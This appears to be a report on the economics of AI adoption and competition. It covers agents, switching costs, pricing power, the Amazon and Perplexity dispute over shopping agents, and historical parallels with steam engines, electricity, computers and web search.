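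A generative model comes already trained and takes instructions in ordinary language. If a subscription costs $240 a year and saves an employee $10 on each report, it pays for itself after 24 reports. Employees can start using AI without waiting for their firm to adopt it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys from late 2025 in which about 18 per cent of firms had adopted AI but about 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for work. One figure counts firms and the other counts workers, and large firms employ many people, but some of the gap comes from workers using AI on their own. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also finds that workers use AI at some firms that have not formally adopted it.

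Starting is therefore cheap, which helps small firms, but using AI widely still takes work. In the Census Bureau's data, 57 per cent of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business areas, most often sales and marketing. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

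Agents bring back some of the costs of analytics. An agent that handles refunds needs access to the firm's orders, payments and email, and somebody has to decide what it may do without asking. Access makes an agent much more useful. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) shows that the number of developers starting to use OpenAI's Codex jumped in June 2025, when OpenAI gave it internet access.

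The firm may also have to reorganise the work around the agent, as factories had to change their layout to get the full benefit of electric motors. If a clerk still copies every refund into a spreadsheet for a manager to approve once a week, a faster agent saves the customer no time.

Firms also have to supervise the AI. The agent company TinyFish cites a study of 306 practitioners in which 68 per cent of the agents in commercial use took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. Supervision adds a cost to every unit, which reduces the saving. If an agent does $12 of work on each order and checking it costs $2, the firm saves $10 per order and needs 5,000 orders to recover a fixed cost of $50,000. If checking costs $11, the firm saves $1 per order and needs 50,000. More reliable agents would need less checking, so they would help small firms a great deal even at the same price.

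Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) suggests that people take up agents more slowly than chatbots. In a survey of 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026, 81 per cent had tried a chatbot for research but only 20 per cent had adopted a coding agent. Coding agents are newer, which explains some of the difference. Researchers at top universities were 40 per cent more likely than others to use a coding agent.

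### More code than finished software

Software developers have adopted agents faster than most professions, but even they have turned only part of the gain into finished products. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because apparent non-users at the time of adoption could have been using AI privately.

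The study measured output at several stages. A commit is a saved batch of changes to a program, and a release is a version packaged for people to use. Tools that complete code as the developer types raised commits by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer took the increase to 140 per cent, and agents that work alone took it to 180 per cent. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50 per cent, and releases by 30 per cent. The releases figure excludes agents that work alone, because they cannot publish releases themselves, so it is best compared with the 140 per cent increase in commits.

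People may adopt a tool just when they are about to be busy, which would make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with Docker, a popular programming tool that does not use AI. Docker's adopters also became more active, but the increase settled at about 23 per cent, far below the effect of the AI tools.

Demirer and colleagues favour the explanation that a person still has to review the code, test it and decide whether to release it. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, 36 of them spent writing code. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, those 36 hours shrink to 13 and the release takes 77 hours, so the developer can produce 30 per cent more releases. Even if writing the code took no time, the other 64 hours would limit the increase to 56 per cent. This example assumes that code cannot make up for missing review. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity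 of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. Zero would mean that the two must be used in fixed proportions, so 0.25 means that one is a poor substitute for the other. They call their model highly stylised, and their data exclude companies' internal software and private projects.

Output can rise more where a firm has built its work around agents. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled its researchers' effective output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Even if his estimate is right, the gain in research could be much smaller than the gain in code.

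By Teece's reasoning, when code becomes cheaper to produce, value moves to whoever has what is still scarce, such as experienced reviewers and existing customers. Reviewers can change employers, so much of the gain from their work may go to them as higher pay. A firm keeps more of the gain from its customers, who are harder for a rival to win over.

Demirer and colleagues' evidence from four software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, suggests that customers are hard to win. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's store, but total use of new apps in the three months after release has not risen on any of the four. A growing share of new apps fail to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be worse than earlier ones, or users may need more time to find them.

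## Distribution channels and control of access to customers

A *distribution channel* is the route by which a product reaches its users. Many of the new apps that failed to find an audience had no cheap way of reaching people. Apple, Microsoft and Amazon have one because hundreds of millions of people already use their phones, office software and shops. A company that controls a channel can charge other firms for access or keep them out. When several models are about equally good, the channel can be worth more than the model.

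### Why customers stay

A *switching cost* is whatever a customer has to spend, in money, time or risk, to change supplier. A customer gains from switching only if

monthly advantage of the new product × months it lasts > switching cost

Suppose a rival's model is worth $25 a month more to a customer, and the current supplier will catch up in four months. Switching would gain the customer $100 in total, so a customer who would lose $150 worth of time by switching should stay. If the rival's lead lasted two years, the gain would be $600 and the customer should switch. Fast copying therefore hurts a developer that has the best model but few customers, because its lead runs out before most people have a reason to switch.

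Several kinds of channel make it easier for customers to stay with a supplier they already use. With a default, such as the assistant that opens when somebody holds down a button on a phone, the user doesn't have to do anything. Bundling gives the existing supplier a price advantage. If a company already pays for office software and can add the maker's AI assistant for $5 per employee per month, a separate assistant that costs $20 has to be worth $15 more. Cloud marketplaces save paperwork, since a firm can buy a model under the contract and security checks it already has in place with Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

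Other channels depend on permission. In the United States, a company generally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration to sell software that diagnoses disease, so a laboratory with a better model has to wait for clearance or sell through a company that has it. Earning customers' trust causes a similar delay, even without a regulator. A bank wants to know that a supplier will protect its data and still be in business in five years, and a new firm can't prove that quickly.

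Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, uses share prices to look for the value of these assets. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Between the close on 15 July and 17 July, Z.ai's shares fell 35.1 per cent and MiniMax's fell 17.1 per cent. Alibaba's fell only 0.7 per cent and Tencent's 1.3 per cent, although both companies develop large models. Taboga argues that the conglomerates can still earn money from AI through their other products and customers, while Z.ai and MiniMax depend on selling their models.

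Share prices are weak evidence for this because, as Taboga warns, other news moved markets that week. Models are also a small part of Alibaba's business, so its share price would hardly reflect a loss that would ruin a specialist. But both explanations imply that a company that sells only models is badly exposed to new competitors.

### How readily customers switch

Customers who use several suppliers at once are *multi-homing*, and they can easily move work from one to another. Multi-homing is common among chatbot users. Among 237 users surveyed for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4 per cent had used at least two assistants in the past six months and 52.9 per cent at least three. The sample was small, and the respondents were unusually keen on technology. About 31 per cent of Claude's users had switched to it from another assistant, compared with 9 per cent of ChatGPT's, which fits the idea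 that most people start with ChatGPT and try others later.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied firms that send requests to models from their own software, using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models. The share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to 50 per cent in mid-2025. But most firms using several models still gave over 90 per cent of their work to one of them, so they seem to have been testing the others.

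A firm can rely on one model without being locked into it. If it gives 95 per cent of its work to one model in March and 95 per cent to another in June, it does little multi-homing, but neither supplier has much power over it. The top model on OpenRouter usually led for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025.

Some of that turnover must come from new customers picking the newest model, because the market was growing fast. Demirer and colleagues also found that when Anthropic released a new version of its Sonnet model, it mostly took work from older versions, so those customers stayed with Anthropic. Open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones with similar test scores but never reached 30 per cent of use. Customers may not believe the scores, or they may be paying for reliability and trust. OpenRouter's customers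 are probably more willing to switch than most, since they chose a service that makes switching easy.

Stored history is another possible switching cost. Each time a user continues a long conversation, the program sends the whole history to the model again. The supplier can keep a processed copy, called a cache, and charge much less to reread it. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared the cost of sending the same history to a DeepSeek model that had cached it and to an Alibaba model that had not. With a history of 100,000 tokens, the request to the new supplier cost about 25 times as much.

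The sums involved in switching suppliers are tiny. If the request to DeepSeek cost 1 cent, the same request to Alibaba cost 25 cents, and DeepSeek would have charged about 45 cents without its cache. The user pays the 25 cents only once, because Alibaba then has its own cache.

The experiment measured only the price of moving text. An agent that has permission to use a company's email and accounts, and has learned who approves which invoices, is much harder to replace, because the company would have to set up those permissions again and correct the new agent's mistakes. Switching costs will therefore probably be higher for agents than for chatbots.

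### Charging for use and charging for access

A supplier whose customers can't easily leave has to decide how to charge them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025), Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton model a country that buys AI from a single foreign supplier, which can charge a usage fee for each unit of output and an access fee for each firm. The usage fee raises the cost of every unit, so prices go up. The access fee adds to each firm's fixed costs, so fewer firms survive and consumers have less variety.

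The following example uses their formulas with invented numbers and, unlike the full model, keeps wages and total spending constant. Customers spend $48 million a year on an industry's products. Each firm charges 1.5 times its unit cost, so a third of the spending, $16 million, is available to cover fixed costs. Without AI, a unit costs $125 to make and each firm has fixed costs of $64,000, so the industry can support 250 firms.

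With AI, a unit needs only $64 of labour, so if the supplier charges $36 a unit, the total cost is $100. Demand in the example rises by about 3 per cent when a firm cuts its price by 1 per cent, so a firm's profit before fixed costs is proportional to 1 divided by the square of its unit cost. A firm with AI therefore makes (125/100)², or 1.56, times as much as a firm without it, whose unit cost is $125, and can afford fixed costs of $100,000 instead of $64,000. The supplier can take the extra $36,000 as an access fee. If the AI costs nothing to run, these two fees earn the supplier more than any other pair.

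| | Usage fee | Access fee | Price | Firms | Supplier's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | none | $187.50 | 250 | none |
| AI, no regulation | $36 | $36,000 | $150 | 160 | $17.3 million |
| Usage fee capped at $16 | $16 | $92,250 | $120 | 102 | $15.8 million |
| Access fee banned | $61 | none | $187.50 | 250 | $15.6 million |
| Both fees capped | $16 | $36,000 | $120 | 160 | $12.2 million |

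A $16 cap on the usage fee costs the supplier $5.1 million in usage revenue. The cap also makes AI worth more to each firm, so the supplier can raise the access fee and recover $3.7 million. Banning the access fee instead costs the supplier $5.8 million, of which it recovers $4.1 million by raising the usage fee.

Customers gain nothing when only one fee is capped. With the usage fee capped, they pay $120 instead of $150 but have 102 firms to choose from instead of 160, and by the model's measure of welfare the two changes cancel exactly. They are no better off in any of the first four rows than they were without AI, because the supplier takes the whole gain. With both fees capped, they pay $120 and still have 160 firms. This is why Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a regulator has to watch both fees.

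In the full model, AI can replace some workers and push down their wages. If the price of AI then rises, goods become more expensive but the jobs don't come back, because firms that have adopted AI don't return to the old method over a small price rise. The fees firms pay for AI also go abroad, so the country's income can fall even though its firms have become more productive.

These results depend on the supplier having no rivals. If an open-weight model with no access fee let firms make a unit for $70, a supplier charging only for use could ask for at most $6 a unit instead of $61. Switching costs would let it charge existing customers somewhat more. Athey and Scott Morton accept that open models and fast followers may limit suppliers' power, and that limiting profits too strictly could weaken the incentive to develop AI.

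### The price a firm with market power would choose

Economists often use Lerner's rule to work out the most profitable price:

(P − MC)/P = 1/ε

P is the price, MC is the cost of supplying one more unit, and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. If ε is 5, the most profitable price is 25 per cent above cost. If customers are less able to leave and ε is 2.5, the most profitable price is 67 per cent above cost.

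*The Price of Intelligence* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2025) models a firm with a monopoly on an AI that can do a particular job at half the cost of a worker. At first the AI competes with people who do the job, and the most profitable price is about 32 per cent above cost. As workers move to other jobs, at an assumed 4 per cent a year, the firm faces less competition, and the markup eventually reaches 50 per cent.

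Leading AI firms say they care about society as well as profit, so Lehr and Restrepo calculate what such a firm would charge. A firm willing to give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the economy would charge about 15 per cent above cost at first and 20 per cent later. A firm that cared only about profit and preventing sudden wage losses would at first charge more than the most profitable price, to give workers time to adjust.

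Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a powerful AI firm would serve society best by not using its market power, except perhaps at the very beginning. Restrepo is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. The percentages come from assumptions about costs and demand, and they aren't estimates of what any laboratory charges. They are also little help in judging whether a firm with investors to repay would accept half the markup it could get.

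### Who answers for the work

Vertical AI firms sell AI products for one kind of work, such as accounting or law. Some investors now advise them to "go headless", which means giving up their own user interfaces and letting general-purpose agents call on their expertise in the background. *Going Headless* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) uses Teece's three asset types to work out which firms should follow this advice.

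- **Generic:** any firm can rent computing power.
- **Specialised:** private data about a field, such as a large set of past insurance claims, helps its owner, but the AI could work with other data.
- **Cospecialised:** a licensed accountant's signature, a procedure that regulators accept, a record of the evidence and an official set of accounts are worth more with AI, and AI's output is worth little in an audit without them.

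Hydari and Muzaffar expect lasting profit to come mainly from the cospecialised assets, because they make somebody accountable for the result. If a company needs an audit, several agents could check its invoices, and the company can easily test a sample of the results. But a bank that relies on the audit needs to know what evidence supports it and who is responsible if it is wrong, and a better model doesn't provide either.

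The right choice therefore depends on the task. A firm that extracts figures from invoices can safely sell that service to any agent, because customers can easily check the output. A firm that produces audit opinions should let agents start the work but keep the evidence and the approval step in its own system. Many firms do both kinds of work. A legal AI firm, for example, could offer citation checking to every agent while keeping control of the process for filing a brief.

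A company that hands this work to a general agent also takes on what Hydari and Muzaffar call *rule debt*. One employee writes an instruction such as "approve refunds below $200", others write their own versions, and when the policy changes nobody knows where all the instructions are.

The argument rests on theory and selected examples, and it leaves open who would earn the rent. In accounting, the accountant signs rather than the software company. Hydari and Muzaffar note that in industrial maintenance the machine's operator is accountable, while the AI firm supplies evidence and recommendations. Accounting firms and operators might therefore keep most of the profit. Accountability can also become less scarce. Lawyers now let software sort large numbers of lawsuit documents, and American regulators allow automated investment advisers if they meet the same duties to clients as human advisers.

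### Agents inside other firms' software

A chatbot can answer a question without anyone else's cooperation, but an agent that buys shoes or files an expense claim has to work inside another firm's software. That firm can help the agent, charge for access or block it.

Amazon has tried to keep some AI agents off its site. Its dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company whose agent shops on Amazon for users, became public in November 2025, according to Campbell's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (2026). Amazon won a court order that stopped the agent from buying on its site, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the order on 4 August 2026. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that Perplexity had broken computer-hacking law, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*.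 They reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, visits the site through the agent, according to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026).

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law in an amended complaint filed on 21 September, which also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). No court had yet decided the contract claim.

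Amazon had also begun to block Muse, an assistant from Meta, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Users who sent Muse to the shop saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking the conditions they had accepted. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords.

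Amazon also has a commercial reason to oppose shopping agents. It told Business Insider that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Agents also have no reason to spend time on advertisements. If agents did most of the shopping, Amazon would still sell and deliver the goods, but it would have less influence over what people buy. The Ninth Circuit's ruling weakens one legal means of keeping agents out, but a shop can still use technical means to block any agent it can recognise.

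### Partnerships and their limits

Other software owners have chosen to cooperate. Thomson Reuters, which sued Ross Intelligence for copying from Westlaw, has connected CoCounsel, its own legal assistant, with Anthropic's products. Hydari and Muzaffar describe three kinds of arrangement between an agent's owner and a product company:

- The product company connects through an open standard such as the Model Context Protocol, a common way for agents to reach outside tools, without negotiating a contract.
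- The two companies negotiate a contract but don't share revenue, as Thomson Reuters and Anthropic did.
- They share revenue, or the agent's owner takes a fee on each sale, as the large cloud marketplaces do.

An open standard makes it easier for a product company to reach customers but gives it no say over what the agent does next. The agent's owner can build its own version of the product or make the agent try a competitor's tool first. The owner can also see which tools people use and where they fail, even if its contract bars it from training on customers' data. A negotiated contract offers more protection, such as required notice before a change, but can't cover every future decision about which tool the agent prefers.

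OpenAI's plugins show the risk of relying on one AI company to reach customers. In 2023 the software company Wolfram was a featured partner in the plugin programme, which connected outside products to ChatGPT, and OpenAI later closed the programme. Hydari and Muzaffar therefore advise firms to work with several agents and avoid spending heavily on features that are useful with only one.

Model developers depend on partners too. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all have their own AI products. A developer that can reach customers directly and through three competing clouds is in a much stronger position than one that relies on a single cloud, because no single cloud can demand much from it.

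### Whether agents weaken existing channels

Agents may also make channels less valuable, the opposite of what Amazon's blocks suggest. Most of the channels described above work because people don't have the time to search, compare and move, which an agent could do for them. The customer who passed up a $100 gain because moving would take $150 worth of time would switch if an agent could do the work for $5. An agent could also check every day for cheaper suppliers, and its choice would not depend on which program came with the phone.

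The same reasoning applies to businesses. Hydari and Muzaffar point out that customers used to buy complete packages because combining separate products was too much trouble, and that agents make combining them much easier. OpenRouter already sends a developer's request to a cheaper or faster supplier automatically. The Ninth Circuit saw a similar benefit for shoppers, writing that a ban on Perplexity's agent "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

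An AI agent that shops for people can itself become a distribution channel. A shopper who lets one agent do all the buying will see only the shops that the agent checks, and the company that owns the agent can change that list or charge for a place on it. Gains would then move from the shops to that company. This is less likely if people use several agents, as many now use several chatbots. But each agent needs its own permissions and has to learn its user's habits, so people may settle on one.

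OpenAI's early attempt to charge merchants for sales made through ChatGPT did not go far. In 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT while the merchant paid a small fee. By May 2026 OpenAI was recommending that most developers send buyers to an outside checkout, and only selected partners and test users could take payment inside ChatGPT. Having more than a billion weekly users was not enough to make buying inside ChatGPT the norm, at least while shoppers could still easily buy from merchants directly.

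## Steam, electricity, computers and web search

The evidence on AI's channels is only a year or two old, too recent to tell who will keep the profit. Steam engines, electricity, computers and web search are older, so we know roughly who gained from each. We can check each against the same six properties if we widen "data" to mean any input that rivals couldn't get.

### Steam: a patent, then a shared journal

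Eighteenth-century miners used steam engines to pump water out of mines. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical one in 1712, but it wasted coal because every stroke heated the cylinder and then cooled it again. In 1769 James Watt patented a separate condenser, a second vessel that cooled the steam while the cylinder stayed hot. Engineers compared engines by their *duty*, the pounds of water raised one foot by burning a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, gives a duty of 7 to 10 million for improved Newcomen engines, and 18 million rising to 26 million for Watt's.

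Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, made their profit from a yearly fee for the use of Watt's design, equal to a third of the money the mine saved on coal. They supplied drawings, supervision and a few important parts at cost, and the mine paid for everything else. Suppose a Newcomen engine with a duty of 9 million burned 1,000 tons a year. A Watt engine with a duty of 26 million would burn 346 tons and save 654. Boulton and Watt would receive the price of 218 tons, and the mine would keep the price of the other 436, out of which it had to pay for the engine. A third is far more than the 2.2 per cent that Nordhaus estimated for modern American innovators, though his figure also covers the years after rivals have caught up.

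The fee was worth charging only where coal was expensive. Coal mines had plenty of cheap fuel, so an inefficient engine did them little harm. Cornwall's copper and tin mines had to bring coal from Wales by sea, and Boulton and Watt put up 49 pumping engines in Cornwall between 1777 and 1801.

Boulton and Watt kept this income because the law kept rivals out. Going by the six properties alone, they should have struggled to keep it, because their fixed cost was small (customers paid for the engines) and local engineers could copy the design. Some did, building what Boulton and Watt regarded as pirate engines. But Parliament had extended the patent to 1800, and it was broad enough to cover any engine with a separate condenser. In 1781 Jonathan Hornblower developed a compound engine, which used the same steam twice, but Boulton and Watt refused to license their patent to him and obstructed his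 work. The courts upheld the patent in 1799. When it expired a year later, Cornish mines stopped ordering from Boulton and Watt altogether, although by then the firm sold mainly to factories.

The engines did not improve right away, because the mines neglected them for about ten years after the fees ended. Then in 1811 a group of mine managers hired one of their own, Joel Lean, to publish a monthly report on the design, operation and performance of each engine. At about the same time, Richard Trevithick built a new high-pressure engine and let others copy it. William Pole, who wrote a treatise on the Cornish engine in 1844, found that improvements since 1821 had raised the average duty from 28 million to over 50 million, and the best from 47 million to over 100 million. At 50 million, the mine in the example would burn only 180 tons.

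Nuvolari gives several reasons why Cornish mines shared what they knew. Nobody had a good theory of steam engines, so the best way to design one was to study how existing engines performed. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained from an improvement at any of them. Mines hired engineers job by job, and a good entry in the report helped an engineer find work. Bad memories of Boulton and Watt also put engineers off patents. Cornish engineers took out only 14 of the 873 British steam-engine patents granted between 1750 and 1852, although Nuvolari considers theirs the liveliest engineering community in the country.

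The investors benefited from cheaper pumping. Landowners gained too, because they took a share of the ore, usually between an eighteenth and a tenth, and deposits that cost less to drain were worth more. Once everybody could build a good engine, land containing copper was the scarce resource. The engineers gained mostly reputation. John Taylor, a leading mine owner, wrote in 1830 that since Boulton and Watt's time "no one who has improved our engines has reaped pecuniary reward".

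Nuvolari concludes that a strong, broad patent can slow down a technology that advances through many small improvements. Duty did not improve in the ten years after the patent ended in 1800, which suggests that removing the patent was not enough without the journal. The journal wasn't enough either, because duty improved fastest while copper mining was expanding and engineers had many new engines to build, and it declined slowly after the 1850s even though Lean's family kept publishing until 1904.

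The comparison with AI is weakest on who shares information. The Cornish mines used steam engines, and a mine lost little when its neighbour pumped water more cheaply. A model developer that published its methods would help rivals take its customers. A closer equivalent would be a group of hospitals or insurers publishing how well each AI agent performs in their work.

### Electricity: many small plants, then a few large ones

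Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, but for decades many factories, hotels and streetcar companies generated their own electricity. Utilities produced only about 42 per cent of American electricity in 1902, according to the Census Bureau's *Historical Statistics of the United States*. By 1920 they produced about 70 per cent.

Samuel Insull, who had been Edison's secretary, did more than anyone to bring this about. He took over Chicago Edison in 1892 and saw that a power station's cost depends on peak demand, since the owner has to build enough capacity to meet the peak and pay for it all day. His solution, which the historian Thomas Hughes describes in *Networks of Power* (1983), was to find customers who needed power at different times. If each kilowatt of capacity costs $100 a year, homes that use it for four hours in the evening can share that cost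 with a factory that uses it for ten hours in the day.

| Customers | Hours in use each day | Capacity cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Homes only | 4 | 6.8 cents |
| Factory only | 10 | 2.7 cents |
| Both | 14 | 2.0 cents |

The factory saves money by giving up its own power plant, and the homes save much more. Insull offered low prices to customers who used power when others didn't, and every new kind of customer made it easier to win the next. A company that runs AI models also benefits from steady demand, because an idle chip costs almost as much as a busy one. A provider with customers in many time zones can spread that cost better than a firm that runs an open-weight model for its own staff during office hours.

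Copying was easy in this industry because General Electric and Westinghouse, the main equipment makers, pooled their patents in 1896 and sold generators to anybody. But rivals could not cheaply duplicate the network of wires, since a second set down the same street would double the cost without selling any more power. The wires were also the only way to reach customers. In 1898 Insull proposed that state commissions regulate prices and give each company its own territory. This suited him because he expected to own the surviving company. Wisconsin and New York set up such commissions in 1907, and most other states followed.

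Regulation limited prices but for a long time did not restrict ownership. Investors gained control of local utilities through *holding companies*, which exist to own shares in other companies. If a utility raised $100 million, half from bonds and half from voting shares, an investor could control it by owning slightly more than $25 million of its shares. If a holding company owned those shares and had raised its own money in the same way, an investor could control both companies with about $6.3 million. With two more holding companies on top, about $390,000 was enough to control the $100 million utility. By 1932 the eight largest groups, including Insull's, controlled almost three quarters of the privately owned industry.

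The same arithmetic made the groups fragile. If the utility earns $8 million and owes $3 million in interest, $5 million is left for shareholders. If earnings fall to $3 million, the bondholders take all of it and the holding companies above have no income to pay their own interest. Insull's group collapsed in 1932. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 made the Securities and Exchange Commission break up most of the groups, leaving each with a single connected system. Congress repealed the act in 2005.

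Electricity users did much better than most of the holding companies' shareholders. American homes paid about 16 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1902 and 6 cents in 1930, while consumer prices overall nearly doubled. Regulation helped protect customers, and large ones such as factories could also go back to generating their own power if the utility charged too much.

### Why electricity took forty years to pay off

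The largest gains from electricity went to factories and their customers, and these gains came late. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David pointed out that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899 and did not pass half until about 1920.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts down to each machine. Machines that needed the most power had to stand close to the engine, and owners built upwards over several floors to keep the shafts short. All the shafts had to turn even if only one machine was running. The first factories to adopt electricity mostly swapped the steam engine for a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved some coal but changed little else.

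The bigger gain came from putting a small motor on each machine. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-storey buildings and switch off whatever they weren't using. Changing over required a new building or an expensive conversion, so an owner with a sound old factory had good reason to wait until it wore out. Architects, engineers and managers also had to learn to design the new plants. David attributed about half of the speed-up in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to these small motors.

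David wrote this to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much. His case gives a reason to expect a delay with AI too, particularly with agents, which are most useful when a firm rearranges the work around them. The delay may not last forty years, since software is quicker to replace than a brick building and about a quarter of American businesses already report using AI. The 1920s productivity boom also had other causes, including the spread of the moving assembly line, so estimates of electricity's contribution depend on how one separates it from the others.

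Electricity is a poor model for competition between AI developers in two other ways. Every kilowatt-hour is the same, so no utility could charge extra for better electricity, whereas the leading laboratories can charge extra for better models. Several AI developers can also reach the same customer over one internet connection without each building its own wires, which removes the main reason for giving each supplier a territory.

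### Computers: how modules moved the profit

Until the mid-1960s a company bought everything for its computer from one maker, and its programs usually wouldn't run on any other model, even one from the same maker. In 1964 IBM, which already led the market, announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs and use the same printers and disk drives. The System/360 cost about $5 billion to develop and launch, more than IBM's revenue that year.

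The System/360 was *modular*, meaning that engineers could change one part without redesigning the rest, as long as the part still fitted the agreed connections. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark show in *Design Rules* (2000) why this is so valuable. Suppose the change in value from a new design is uncertain, with an average of zero and a typical spread of σ, and follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. The maker can test the design and keep the old one if it's worse, so the expected gain is about 0.4σ. Now split the product into 25 independent modules, each with a spread of σ/5. Each module has an expected gain of 0.08σ, and together they give 2σ, five times as much. In general,

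expected gain = 0.4σ × √(number of modules)

The maker can keep the good modules and drop the bad ones, but it must accept or reject a single large design as a whole. This assumes that the modules are independent and that testing is free.

Modularity also let outsiders make a single module. Several IBM engineers left to build disk drives that plugged into IBM's computers. Gene Amdahl, a chief designer of the System/360, left in 1970 and later sold a whole computer that ran IBM's software. IBM still kept most of the market because it decided how the parts connected.

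Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999), in *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, explain why a leader can last so long. Customers who have written programs and trained staff for one *platform*, a set of standard parts that buyers and sellers build around, don't want to switch and start again, and software makers write for the platform with the most customers. Few firms succeeded by competing directly with IBM. Newcomers did better by first selling to people IBM had ignored, as Digital Equipment did with small computers for engineers, and later moving into IBM's market.

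IBM then made it much easier for rivals to enter the personal computer market. To launch its PC quickly in 1981, it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, neither exclusively. The main piece IBM owned was the BIOS, a short program that starts the machine. Compaq wrote its own version without copying IBM's code, and dozens of companies were soon selling compatible computers. In 1987 IBM tried to take back control with a new design that rivals would have to license. Most rivals and their customers stayed with the old design, and IBM sold its PC business to Lenovo in 2005.

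Suppose customers will pay $2,000 for a computer whose parts and assembly cost $1,200. If many firms can supply every part except one, competition pushes the prices of those parts down to cost, and the only maker of the remaining part can charge up to $800 above its own cost. If a second firm learns to make that part, most of the $800 goes to customers.

The PC had two such parts, the operating system and the processor. Copyright prevented anyone from copying Microsoft's operating system, and a rival system would have lacked the programs people wanted. Intel at first licensed its processor designs to other chipmakers, partly because IBM insisted on a second supplier, but it kept the 386 processor of 1985 almost entirely to itself. In the 1999 financial year, Microsoft earned $7.8 billion on sales of $19.7 billion, while Dell, the most successful PC maker of the time, earned $1.5 billion on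 sales of $18.2 billion.

Users also gained a great deal from cheap computers, again after a wait. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. In a 1996 paper, Bresnahan and Greenstein studied firms replacing large computers with networks of small ones. Firms with the most complicated systems tended to switch last, because they had the most to rebuild. Big firms are ahead in adopting AI, but they may not be ahead in uses that require replacing their main systems.

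Microsoft's position is an imperfect guide to a model developer's. A copy of Windows costs almost nothing to supply, while a model developer pays for computing power every time a customer uses the model. Switching is also often easier for a model's customers, because they can send the same written instructions to a different model, while a program written for Windows would not run on a rival system without a lot of work. Switching from an agent with years of permissions and stored habits might be harder, and so closer to switching from Windows.

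Antitrust law also affected the outcome. The American government sued IBM for monopolisation in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982, so IBM designed and launched the PC while it was on trial. Some historians think this made IBM reluctant to control its suppliers, but IBM was also in a hurry to launch the PC, so it's hard to tell how much the lawsuit mattered. Around the time of the lawsuit, IBM also began charging separately for software, which made it easier for independent software companies to grow.

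### Web search: open standards and one dominant firm

The web is even more open than the PC. Nobody owns the rules by which browsers and websites exchange pages, and anyone may set up a site or copy public pages into a search index. There were many search engines in the late 1990s. Vaheesan (2026) recalls in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that Google overtook AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos by offering a cleaner page and better results. Azoulay and colleagues add that competitors understood the technology behind Google's search engine well, and that Google kept its users through good execution and steady improvement.

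In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegal monopolies in both search and the text advertisements beside its search results. Google had 89.2 per cent of American searches and 94.9 per cent of those on mobile devices, while Microsoft's Bing had 5.5 and 1.3 per cent, according to iClarified's *Judge Rules Google Illegally Monopolized Search Market* (2024). Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 8,000 overall and 9,000 on mobile. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google* reports Mehta's findings that Google's share had been above 80 per cent since at least 2009 and that high capital costs, control of the main distribution channels, brand recognition and scale protected it.

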